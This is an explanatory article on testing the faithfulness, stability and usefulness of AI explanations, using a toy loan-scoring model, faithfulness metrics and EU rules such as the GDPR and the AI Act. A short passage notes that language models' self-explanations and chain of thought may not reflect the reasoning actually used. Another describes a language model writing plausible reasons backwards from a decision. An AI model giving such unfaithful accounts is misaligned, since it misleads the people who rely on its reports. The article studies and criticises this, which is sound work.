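# How to verify that AI explanations are faithful, stable and useful

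## What an AI explanation claims, and how it can fail

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for what a model does. An explanation is a statement, a list of scores, a stretch of highlighted text or an example that someone offers as an account of why a model gave a particular output. People want explanations because they cannot read most capable models directly. A large neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look at those weights and see why the network rejected a loan application. Engineers therefore usually apply a second procedure that probes the finished model and produces what is called a post hoc explanation.

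The second procedure relies on its own assumptions, and it can produce an account that reads well but is untrue of the model. The recipient, such as a loan applicant or a regulator enforcing a legal duty to explain, typically has nothing to compare the account with. Checking it starts with working out what it claims. This takes care because the common kinds of explanation make quite different claims, and some leave part of the claim unstated.

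### A loan model small enough to check

It helps to have a toy model on which anyone can verify an explanation by arithmetic. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sketch a lender's model with four adverse factors. A short credit history and high utilisation (using up much of one's available credit) add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. A delinquency, meaning a late or missed payment, adds 3, and many recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Write H, U, D and Q for the four factors, each 1 if present and 0 if absent:

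$$s = 4 \cdot H \cdot U + 3 \cdot D + 2.5 \cdot Q$$

To turn the sketch into a complete (and invented) decision rule, suppose the lender denies the loan when s is above 6. The applicant has all four factors, so s = 9.5 and the lender denies the loan. Many explanations also need a comparison case to measure differences from, called the reference input or baseline. Here the baseline is a person with none of the four factors, for whom s = 0.

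Almost everything awkward about this model comes from the product H·U. A short history counts against an applicant only when combined with high utilisation, and vice versa. D and Q together reach only 5.5, which is not enough for a denial under the cut-off, so the lender denies only applicants who have both H and U.

### The kinds of explanation

Feature attributions give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. One widely used method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The resulting explanation is a claim that the model behaves roughly like this sum near that one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful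 explanation of this form if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The method switches features on one at a time, records how much the model's output changes at each step, and averages each feature's change over every possible order. The claim is that these averages add up exactly to the difference between a starting value and the model's output.

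Gradient methods are simpler. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to every pixel and drew the large derivatives as bright spots on a map. The claim is that a small change to a bright pixel would move the score more than the same change to a dimmer one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is much more than a derivative can establish.

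A rationale identifies part of the input as the basis for the output, typically a few sentences of a long document, without giving numbers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people marked such passages. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale could mean either that the marked part is enough to support the output or that the output depends on it. In the loan model, the pair H and U fits only the second reading. Removing the pair lowers the score to 5.5, which changes the decision to approval, but keeping only the pair gives a score of 4, which also means approval.

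A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted at £45,000. The explanation shows how the decision depends on facts about the person and deliberately leaves out the model's internal logic. Several counterfactuals can be true at once. The loan applicant would have succeeded with lower credit utilisation, with a longer history, or with no delinquency and fewer inquiries. If the lender reports only one of these, the explanation is true, but the lender has chosen which one the applicant hears.

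A self-explanation is text a language model generates to explain its answer, and the claim is that the reasons given produced the answer. A chain of thought is reasoning text the model generates before it answers. Because the answer can depend on that text, readers tend to assume that the written steps are the ones the model actually used to reach it. But the model generates both kinds of text much as it generates any other, and nothing in that process guarantees a true account.

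Some explanations are labels for a model's internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that engineers train to split the model's internal activity into many features. People then try to label each feature by studying the inputs that activate it. When they label a feature "missed payments", they claim that it becomes active when a text mentions missed payments. Often they also make the stronger claim that the model relies on the feature when it produces its output.

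### Two attributions for one applicant

The loan model shows how two correct calculations can give different answers. Take Shapley values first. Start at the reference input and switch on the applicant's four factors one by one. There are 24 possible orders. D adds 3 wherever it comes in the order and Q adds 2.5, so those are their averages. H adds 4 if U is already on and nothing if it is not. U comes before H in 12 of the 24 orders, which gives H an average of (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2, and by the same reasoning U also gets 2. In general, the value for feature i is

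$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The other calculation starts with the applicant's own values, resets one factor to its reference value while keeping the other three unchanged, and measures how far the score falls.

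| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score when replaced alone | Score after replacement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, short history | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approve |
| U, high utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | approve |
| D, delinquency | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | deny |
| Q, many inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | deny |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 | | |

The rankings are opposite. On Shapley values the delinquency and the inquiries lead the list, while one-at-a-time replacement puts them at the bottom.

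Both lists are defensible. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the first calculation Baseline Shapley and give three reasons to use it: a feature the model never uses gets zero, features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal shares, and the shares add up to the full difference, here 9.5. The replacement list adds up to 13.5 because it counts the joint effect of 4 twice, which is a defect when dividing responsibility among factors. But its figure of 4 for H is more useful to an applicant deciding which entry on a credit file to dispute first, because correcting that entry would change the score by 4. The Shapley value of 2 for H is not the effect of any single step, since H contributes either 4 or 0 in every order.

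Replacement can also miss a penalty entirely, as Shanklin and colleagues describe. If the penalty applies when *either* of two factors is present, replacing one alone leaves it in place, so the method gives both factors zero. Shapley values do better here, but they can be identical for models that behave differently. If the loan model is changed so that 4 points apply when H or U is present, the Shapley list for this applicant is still 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, even though lowering utilisation gets the loan approved under one model and changes nothing under the other.

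A LIME-style fit can give either answer. Suppose each altered copy keeps each of the applicant's factors with probability p, independently of the others. H matters only in copies that keep U, so the fitted weight on H is 4p. When p is one half, all sixteen combinations are equally likely and the weight is 2. As p approaches 1, the copies become more like the applicant and the weight approaches 4. So part of the disagreement is about the local region, the set of inputs near a case for which an explanation is supposed to hold.

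An explanation also depends on which output it explains. Both lists explain the score, but the applicant received a refusal. One can instead compute Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision, crediting a factor in each order where adding it turns an approval into a denial. D does this only when H and U are already on and Q is not, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders. Q does it only when H and U are on and D is not, also in 2 orders. H and U each do it in 10 orders, so their shares are 5/12 each, while D and Q get 1/12 each. This reverses the ranking even though the method is the same.

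The reference input is also a choice. In the loan model, zero means that an adverse factor is absent, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that an all-zero reference can give odd results elsewhere because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, nobody has a height of zero. "Switching a feature off" also has more than one meaning. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the model's expected output given the features that are still on, and offer shortcuts that treat the features as independent. Sundararajan and Najmi applied the definition without assuming independence to a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. The other seven still received non-zero attributions, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. A fairness auditor who saw the non-zero attributions could conclude that the model used a characteristic when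 it did not.

### Four properties that come apart

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did or would do. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished the two and complained that researchers on language systems often confused them. Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not affect it changes. Usefulness is how much an explanation helps a person with tasks such as predicting the model's behavior, catching its errors or contesting a decision.

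A plausible explanation can be false. If the lender told the applicant that her income was too low, she might well believe it, even though the model has no income input. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written and is then attached to a separate model. Its training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, but does not guarantee that the separate model used those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such an explanation beside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case for that judge.

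In their view, asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The loan model is an exception that supports this point, since anyone can check its explanations by reading the formula.

A faithful explanation can also be useless because it is too complex to understand. Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a large network, a list of every weight would be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer would learn nothing from it. Much smaller models can have the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction when hundreds of features contribute significantly to it, even if every weight is visible.

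An explanation can easily be stable without being true. Suppose a lender's software gives "delinquency" as the main reason to every applicant it denies. An applicant with H, U and Q but a clean payment record scores 6.5, is denied, and reads about a delinquency that does not exist. A change in an explanation can also be correct. If the original applicant lowers her utilisation, the number for H should fall to zero on both lists because her short history no longer counts against her, and an explanation that did not change would be wrong.

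Instability is stronger evidence of a problem when nothing relevant has changed. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) separately requires that identical cases receive identical explanations. LIME can fail this requirement because it generates its altered copies of a case at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by their closeness to the original made the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to overlook. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that, if a model uses similar reasoning for similar cases, one pair of similar cases with different explanations is enough to discredit a method, but no manageable number of matching pairs can prove it faithful.

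An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct an example in which a heat map over a text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, although every map misreports which words mattered. The example is artificial, but some of this effect will occur whenever explanations tend to look better when the model is right. Terminology can hide this problem. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, define "persuasibility" as usefulness to people but measure it by satisfaction or ease of comprehension, which is closer to plausibility as defined above. They warn that optimizing for satisfaction could produce explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the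 system.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model has to leave something out, so a critic who searches hard enough will nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg consider these one-off refutations unproductive. They propose that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

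## How an inaccurate explanation can satisfy a requirement to explain

A rule can require that an explanation exist, that its recipient be able to understand it, or that it describe the decision accurately. An explanation can meet one requirement and fail another, just as it can be plausible without being faithful. European rules for lenders and other users of AI cover in fair detail whether an explanation must be given and how clear it must be. Most deal only briefly with whether it must be accurate, and hardly at all with how anyone would check.

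### What the main rules demand

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses a fully automated process to make a significant decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union mainly considered what counts as meaningful.

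In one Austrian case, an explanation that contradicted the decision satisfied the enforcing authority even after a court had found it inadequate. A mobile operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract at €10 a month, relying on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but the information she received rated her credit standing as very good. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the firm had neither provided meaningful information nor adequately justified withholding it. The firm supplied nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still rejected CK's application to enforce it on the ground that the firm had met its duty.

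CK took the council to court in Vienna, and the court appointed an expert. The expert wanted the firm to give her the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her verify this information, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court feared that a company could supply incorrect information if there were no way to verify it, and it referred the question to the Court of Justice.

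The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This requires accuracy, so Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the assessment behind the refusal came to differ from the favourable one it had sent to CK. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release with no legal force, adds that the person should be able to understand which data the company used and how.

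The Court did not expressly give CK a right to the expert's list of comparison scores or to any other materials for checking the explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company can therefore compare the explanation with the model, but usually only after a complaint.

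The EU's AI Act adds two duties. Article 13 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, to make them transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to interpret their output, and to supply instructions that are correct and clear. This duty helps the bank rather than the applicant. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but does not mention accuracy. A false explanation is arguably not meaningful, and the Court's reading of the GDPR supports that argument, but the wording is open to dispute. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and concludes that it does not cover credit scoring.

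The starting date of these duties is unclear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 whose official text is on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, still lists 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, the same date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* listed before the change. The right therefore seems to apply already, at least formally. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

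The Omnibus provides for fines when a company answers a request from the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 86 has no similar wording about misleading the person affected.

Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski observes that this threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because automation only has to be involved. The borrower can also give her own view and ask for a review, but the lender carries out that review. Again, nothing explicitly requires the explanation to be accurate.

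*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a non-binding document by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates giving an explanation from giving an accurate one. A system satisfies the "explanation" principle if it supplies some evidence or reasons for its output, even if they are incorrect or unintelligible. The "meaningful" principle requires the reasons to be intelligible, and "explanation accuracy" requires them to reflect how the system reached its output, whether or not the output was right. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it is sufficiently confident.

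| Rule | Explanation for the affected person? | Intelligible? | Accurate? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Art. 15(1)(h) | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes, "actually applied" | Data protection authority or court |
| AI Act Art. 13 | No, information for the deployer | Yes, to the deployer | Instructions must be correct | Regulators |
| AI Act Art. 86 | Yes, on request | Yes | Not stated | Regulators, after a complaint |
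| Consumer Credit Directive Art. 18(8) | Yes, on request | Yes | Not stated | The lender on review, and national regulators |
| NIST principles | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a separate principle | Nobody in particular (voluntary) |

### Routes to an inaccurate explanation

An explanation can lose its connection with the decision without anybody lying, most simply when someone writes it backwards from the outcome. Suppose the lender in the loan example gives a language model the applicant's file and the word "denied", and asks for a polite paragraph of reasons. The language model doesn't have the scoring formula, so it will probably mention the delinquency, since lenders generally dislike delinquencies. It may well leave out the combination of short history and high utilisation, without which the lender would have approved the loan. If an employee had typed "approved" by mistake, the language model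 could have written an equally smooth paragraph about the strengths in the file. Models that explain their own answers can have a similar problem, which researchers have tested directly.

Providers can also choose among several defensible explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, as a lender and a rejected applicant often do. The provider controls the model, the explanation method and settings such as the comparison data, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision. There is usually no agreed correct answer that would expose a self-serving choice, and I think this is a bigger problem than the disagreement between explanations.

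In the loan model, the lender could report the top of the Shapley list (the delinquency and the inquiries) or the top of the replacement list (the short history and high utilisation). If the lender earns interest on card balances, it may prefer not to encourage customers to pay them down, so its letter lists the delinquency and the inquiries. The applicant gets the delinquency removed, her score falls to 6.5, and the lender denies her again. She would have to deal with the inquiries as well, whereas lower utilisation alone would have got her the loan. Every number behind the letter was correct, but the letter misled her about what she needed to change to be approved.

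A company may also tune its explanations to what readers like. Suppose it tries five versions of a letter and keeps the one that brings the fewest complaints. Complaints indicate how plausible readers find an explanation, not how faithful it is, and readers may well prefer a letter that gives one familiar cause to one that describes two factors that count only in combination. After a few rounds, the company could eliminate the accurate version without intending to.

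Generic reasons are often true, but they don't explain individual decisions. "Your credit risk was too high", for example, is true of everyone the lender denies. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was hardly more informative. Lists of a model's general weights can also leave a decision unexplained. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court considered such aggregate weights sufficient, but he points out that a model can give half its weight to income in general while credit history decides a particular case. US credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial.

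A provider acting in bad faith can go further and doctor the explanations while leaving the model's decisions almost unchanged.

### Why readers may not notice

People sometimes accept an empty reason as readily as a real one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) reported an experiment with 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university. An experimenter asked to go first, and either gave no reason, said she was in a rush, or said "because I have to make copies". The researchers called the last reason placebic information. It has the form of a reason but adds nothing, since everyone at a copier has to make copies.

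When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. When she had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason helped only when the favour was small. Each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people.

*Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* (Folkes, 1985) partially replicated the study and disputed its interpretation. Folkes found that people's willingness to comply depended on whether the reason seemed within the asker's control, which suggests that they were paying attention to its content. The original authors defended their account, and the dispute is hard to settle from the compliance rates alone.

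Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups, used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, a placebic explanation or a real one. Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. However, the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result also may not apply to decisions such as loan refusals, since Langer's results for the larger favour suggest that people scrutinise reasons more when they have something to lose.

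Even a careful reader usually has nothing to compare an explanation with. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the explanation gave her a very good credit standing, which did not fit with the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her an equally inaccurate explanation that ended in a low score, she would have had no reason to suspect it.

### Whether more detailed policies help

*Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clearer instructions to developers would fix much of this. Its 124 participants came from a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience. Their task, designed to take about eight hours, was to explain a smartphone-based system that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the system in mobile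 clinics and patients' homes.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies. Each policy contained a sentence adapted from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and some added a detailed list of requirements. Some policies, with or without the list, also stated a purpose, which was either to preserve people's dignity or to help humans and AI collaborate effectively. Participants designed general explanations of the system and explanations of individual diagnoses, then assessed their own compliance.

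The researchers judged that 82% of participants provided an evaluation of the model's accuracy, and 68% provided an individual explanation that a machine learning expert could at least understand. Only 2% provided explanations that were clear and accessible to non-technical users, even though most participants said they were writing for such users. The detailed policy asked for language at an eighth-grade reading level, but this made no detectable difference. Participants included some simpler items, such as limitations and how to report harm, more often when the policy asked for them, although compliance was still low. The stated purpose had almost no effect.

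Of the participants, 98% supplied a picture with highlighted pixels or boxes, typically from a standard software library and often without any guidance on how to read it. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a bare array of numbers. A patient could have done very little with these explanations.

The participants' own assessments were a weak safeguard. The researchers agreed with only two of the 31 participants who claimed to provide evidence that their explanations were clear and accessible. Nobody offered credible evidence of reading level, such as a readability score. Some participants claimed compliance by restating the requirement. One said that the individual predictions helped to identify the organisation responsible for the system, but did not name any organisation.

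Professional developers with real patients to talk to might do better than these participants, who were doing homework under a grading rubric that required them to discuss compliance rather than achieve it. Some participants also compared policies with one another. The researchers knew far more about the disease and its screening than the participants did, and acknowledge that this may have made them harsher judges than ordinary users. A more important limit for faithfulness is that neither policy required participants to show that the highlighted pixels had influenced the diagnosis. The experiment therefore provides evidence about intelligibility and unsupported claims of compliance, but does not establish how many of the explanations were accurate.

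### The argument from presence

The case for not relying on the mere presence of an explanation can be set out in steps:

1. A provider can produce a clear explanation without establishing that it describes how the model reached its decision.
2. The recipient usually cannot tell such an explanation from a faithful one by reading it.
3. The people who enforce the requirement often check little beyond whether an explanation exists and reads clearly.
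4. So providers with unfaithful explanations will meet the requirement about as often as providers with faithful ones.
5. So the fact that a provider has met the requirement is little evidence that its explanation is faithful.

The claim about providers is the best supported, since each of the routes above is an example of it. The claim about recipients rests mainly on their lack of access to the model, and the placebic studies add only modest support. The claim about enforcement is the most open to challenge. Vienna's city council fits it well, but the Austrian federal court examined the substance and found the explanation inadequate. Where a regulator compares explanations with the model, the argument no longer applies in this form.

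The move to the conclusion is a matter of probability. Let F mean that a provider's explanation is faithful, and E that the provider supplies an explanation good enough to pass. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(\text{not } F \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid \text{not } F)}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of lenders have faithful explanations to offer. If explaining is voluntary, and all of these lenders explain but only 30% of the others do, then 83% of the lenders that explain do so faithfully. If a law gets 95% of the others to explain too, that share falls to 61%, barely above the 60% for all lenders. As a law gets more lenders to explain, the fact that a lender has explained becomes weaker evidence that its explanation is faithful.

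The argument does not imply that most explanations are false, and requiring them is still useful because an explanation on record is at least a claim that someone can test. CK's case went as far as it did partly because Dun & Bradstreet had put an explanation on record that did not match the refusal.

### Objections

People often give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but no one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. A loan officer may be just as wrong about why she turned someone down.

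If people confabulate, their explanations are also weak evidence of why they made a decision, but that doesn't make a model's explanations any more accurate. Institutions already allow for this weakness to some extent, through appeals, cross-examination and audits of decisions for discrimination. A model is also much easier to test than a loan officer. An investigator with access can rerun the same case with one fact changed, as many times as necessary, without earlier answers affecting later ones. It therefore seems reasonable to require more accuracy from a model's explanations.

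Simplified explanations help people even though they leave things out, and the Court of Justice relied on something similar when it refused to accept a bare formula. But a simplification need not be false. "We would have approved you if your credit utilisation had been lower" omits most of the loan model and is still exactly true of it. "We denied you because of your delinquency" is just as short but false, and an applicant who acted on it would still be denied. Whether a particular simplification helps depends on what the recipient wants to do with it, so someone has to measure how much it helps.

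The most radical critics accept the argument and conclude that regulators should care less about explanations. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), the legal scholars Babic and Cohen argue that post hoc explanations often can't guide people's actions, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgments of blame. They would rather face the choice between a model people can read and a potentially more accurate one they can't. Their earlier paper with Gerke and Evgeniou, *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), argues that regulators of medical AI should concentrate on whether a system is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate.

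This argument is persuasive for a diagnostic tool, because a patient gains more from a scanner that a good trial has shown to work than from a mediocre one that comes with pleasing explanations. It is less persuasive for a loan applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. The lender's model may perform very well on average, but its performance figures won't reveal the error in her file. If the model makes the right decision for 95% of 10,000 applicants, 500 people still have a wrong decision to contest, and they need information about their own cases. Performance tests don't provide that information, so a regulator could reasonably require both performance tests and explanations of individual decisions.

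### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks consumers should get reasons, but that the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP is the wrong kind. These methods mainly help developers find bugs and biases. In his view, giving a borrower the output creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the company formally complies but the borrower still can't act on the explanation.

Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. People expect a judge to explain the facts, the relevant law and the argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired. Górski notes that a Polish court may consult an expert but can't justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. He thinks a bank that buys a credit score should face the same expectation, and should set out the facts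 of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and a chain of reasoning that the customer can challenge. He suggests that language models could eventually draft such justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts.

A justification helps someone who wants to contest a lender's decision. It has to address whether the lender was entitled to use a piece of information, which a list of weights cannot show. She can also reply to it with an argument, without first learning how Shapley values work.

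The analogy with judges is weaker than it looks, though. A judge's written reasons matter partly because a higher court can examine them and overturn the ruling if they fail. Disproving a lender's justification doesn't change the decision if the model made it on other grounds and will make it again. Górski recognizes that an explanation can differ from what the system did, but a persuasive justification can differ from it just as easily, particularly if a language model writes it. Suppose the lender justifies its denial by citing the delinquency and a contract term that allows it to consider late payments, and the applicant proves that the delinquency was a clerical error. If the lender only runs the corrected file through the same model, the model will reject the application again.

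## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

The standard way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the input and run the model again. The tester removes the features that the explanation names and checks how much the model's score changes. If a lender blames a delinquency for its decision but the score hardly moves without it, something is wrong with the explanation. The tester can also do the reverse, keeping the named features and removing all the others. She doesn't need to see the model's weights, but she needs to be able to run it on edited inputs.

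Removing a feature usually means replacing its value, because most models need a value for every input. Testers delete words from text, and blur pixels or paint them grey. In the loan model, removing a factor means setting it to its reference value of 0.

### The main metrics, worked on the loan model

DeYoung and colleagues, who compiled the ERASER datasets, defined two metrics for rationales. Write R for the named features, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without them and $x^{R}$ for the input with nothing else:

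$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the features that mattered should lower the model's score a lot. Sufficiency should be low, because keeping only those features should nearly preserve the score. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value means that the features do suffice. DeYoung and colleagues set s to the probability the model gives its predicted class. For the loan applicant, s can be the risk score of 9.5.

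| Factors named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, D | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| D, Q | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| H, U | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

The explanation that names the short history and the delinquency ranks best of the three on comprehensiveness but worst on sufficiency, where the one that names the delinquency and the inquiries ranks best. The product H·U again causes the difference. Removing H cancels the whole joint penalty of 4, so removing U as well has no further effect, but keeping H without U adds nothing to the score. The pair H and U, which every denied applicant has, doesn't rank first on either metric.

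Attributions rank every feature, so testers can remove features one after another, starting at the top, and plot the score as it falls. The area under this deletion curve should be small. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores features in the same order, and its area should be large. With $S_k$ for the k highest-ranked of d features,

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x^{\setminus S_{k-1}}) + s(x^{\setminus S_k})}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x^{S_{k-1}}) + s(x^{S_k})}{2}$$

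The Shapley list for the loan applicant gives the order D, Q, H, U. The score falls from 9.5 to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0, for a deletion area of 3.81. The list from one-at-a-time replacement gives the order H, U, D, Q, and the score falls from 9.5 to 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0, for a deletion area of 4.56. The order H, D, Q, U has a better deletion area than either list, at 3.19, but a worse insertion area, at 3.31.

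These curves use only the order of the features. Infidelity also uses the numbers, by treating an attribution as a set of predictions. The tester makes a random change I to the input, adds up the attributions of whatever she changed, and compares the total with the actual fall in the score:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

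If she replaces one of the four factors at random, the score falls by 4, 4, 3 or 2.5, depending on the factor. The Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 are off by 2 for H and U, so their mean squared error is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. The replacement list matches all four falls, so its error is 0. If she replaces all four factors together, the score falls by 9.5. The Shapley values add up to exactly 9.5, but the replacement list adds up to 13.5, so its squared error is 16.

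A related metric, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of input features, all of a fixed size, and computes the correlation between the predicted and actual falls in the model's output. Its result can also reverse when only the group size changes.

| Metric | Shapley list | Replacement list |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 3.81 | 4.56 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 4.69 | 3.94 |
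| Infidelity, one factor at a time (lower is better) | 2 | 0 |
| Infidelity, all four together (lower is better) | 0 | 16 |
| Correlation, one factor at a time (higher is better) | −0.75 | 1 |
| Correlation, two factors at a time (higher is better) | 0.45 | −0.34 |

Some researchers measure faithfulness by checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to add up this way pass the check trivially. Replacing all four factors together is the same check, and even an absurd list that gives 9.5 to Q and nothing to the others would pass it.

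### Inputs the model has never seen

The numbers above are exact because the loan formula gives a sensible score for all sixteen combinations of factors. A trained model isn't guaranteed to do this. Suppose a tester resets an applicant's credit history to three months but leaves a late payment from four years ago in the file. No real file looks like that, and the model's training didn't determine what score it should get. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution. If the score drops, the tester can't tell whether the model relied on the length of the history or the impossible file produced an arbitrary score.

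In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested how replacing pixels affects the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 76.68% on clean photographs, but fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed largely because the damaged photographs were so unlike its training data.

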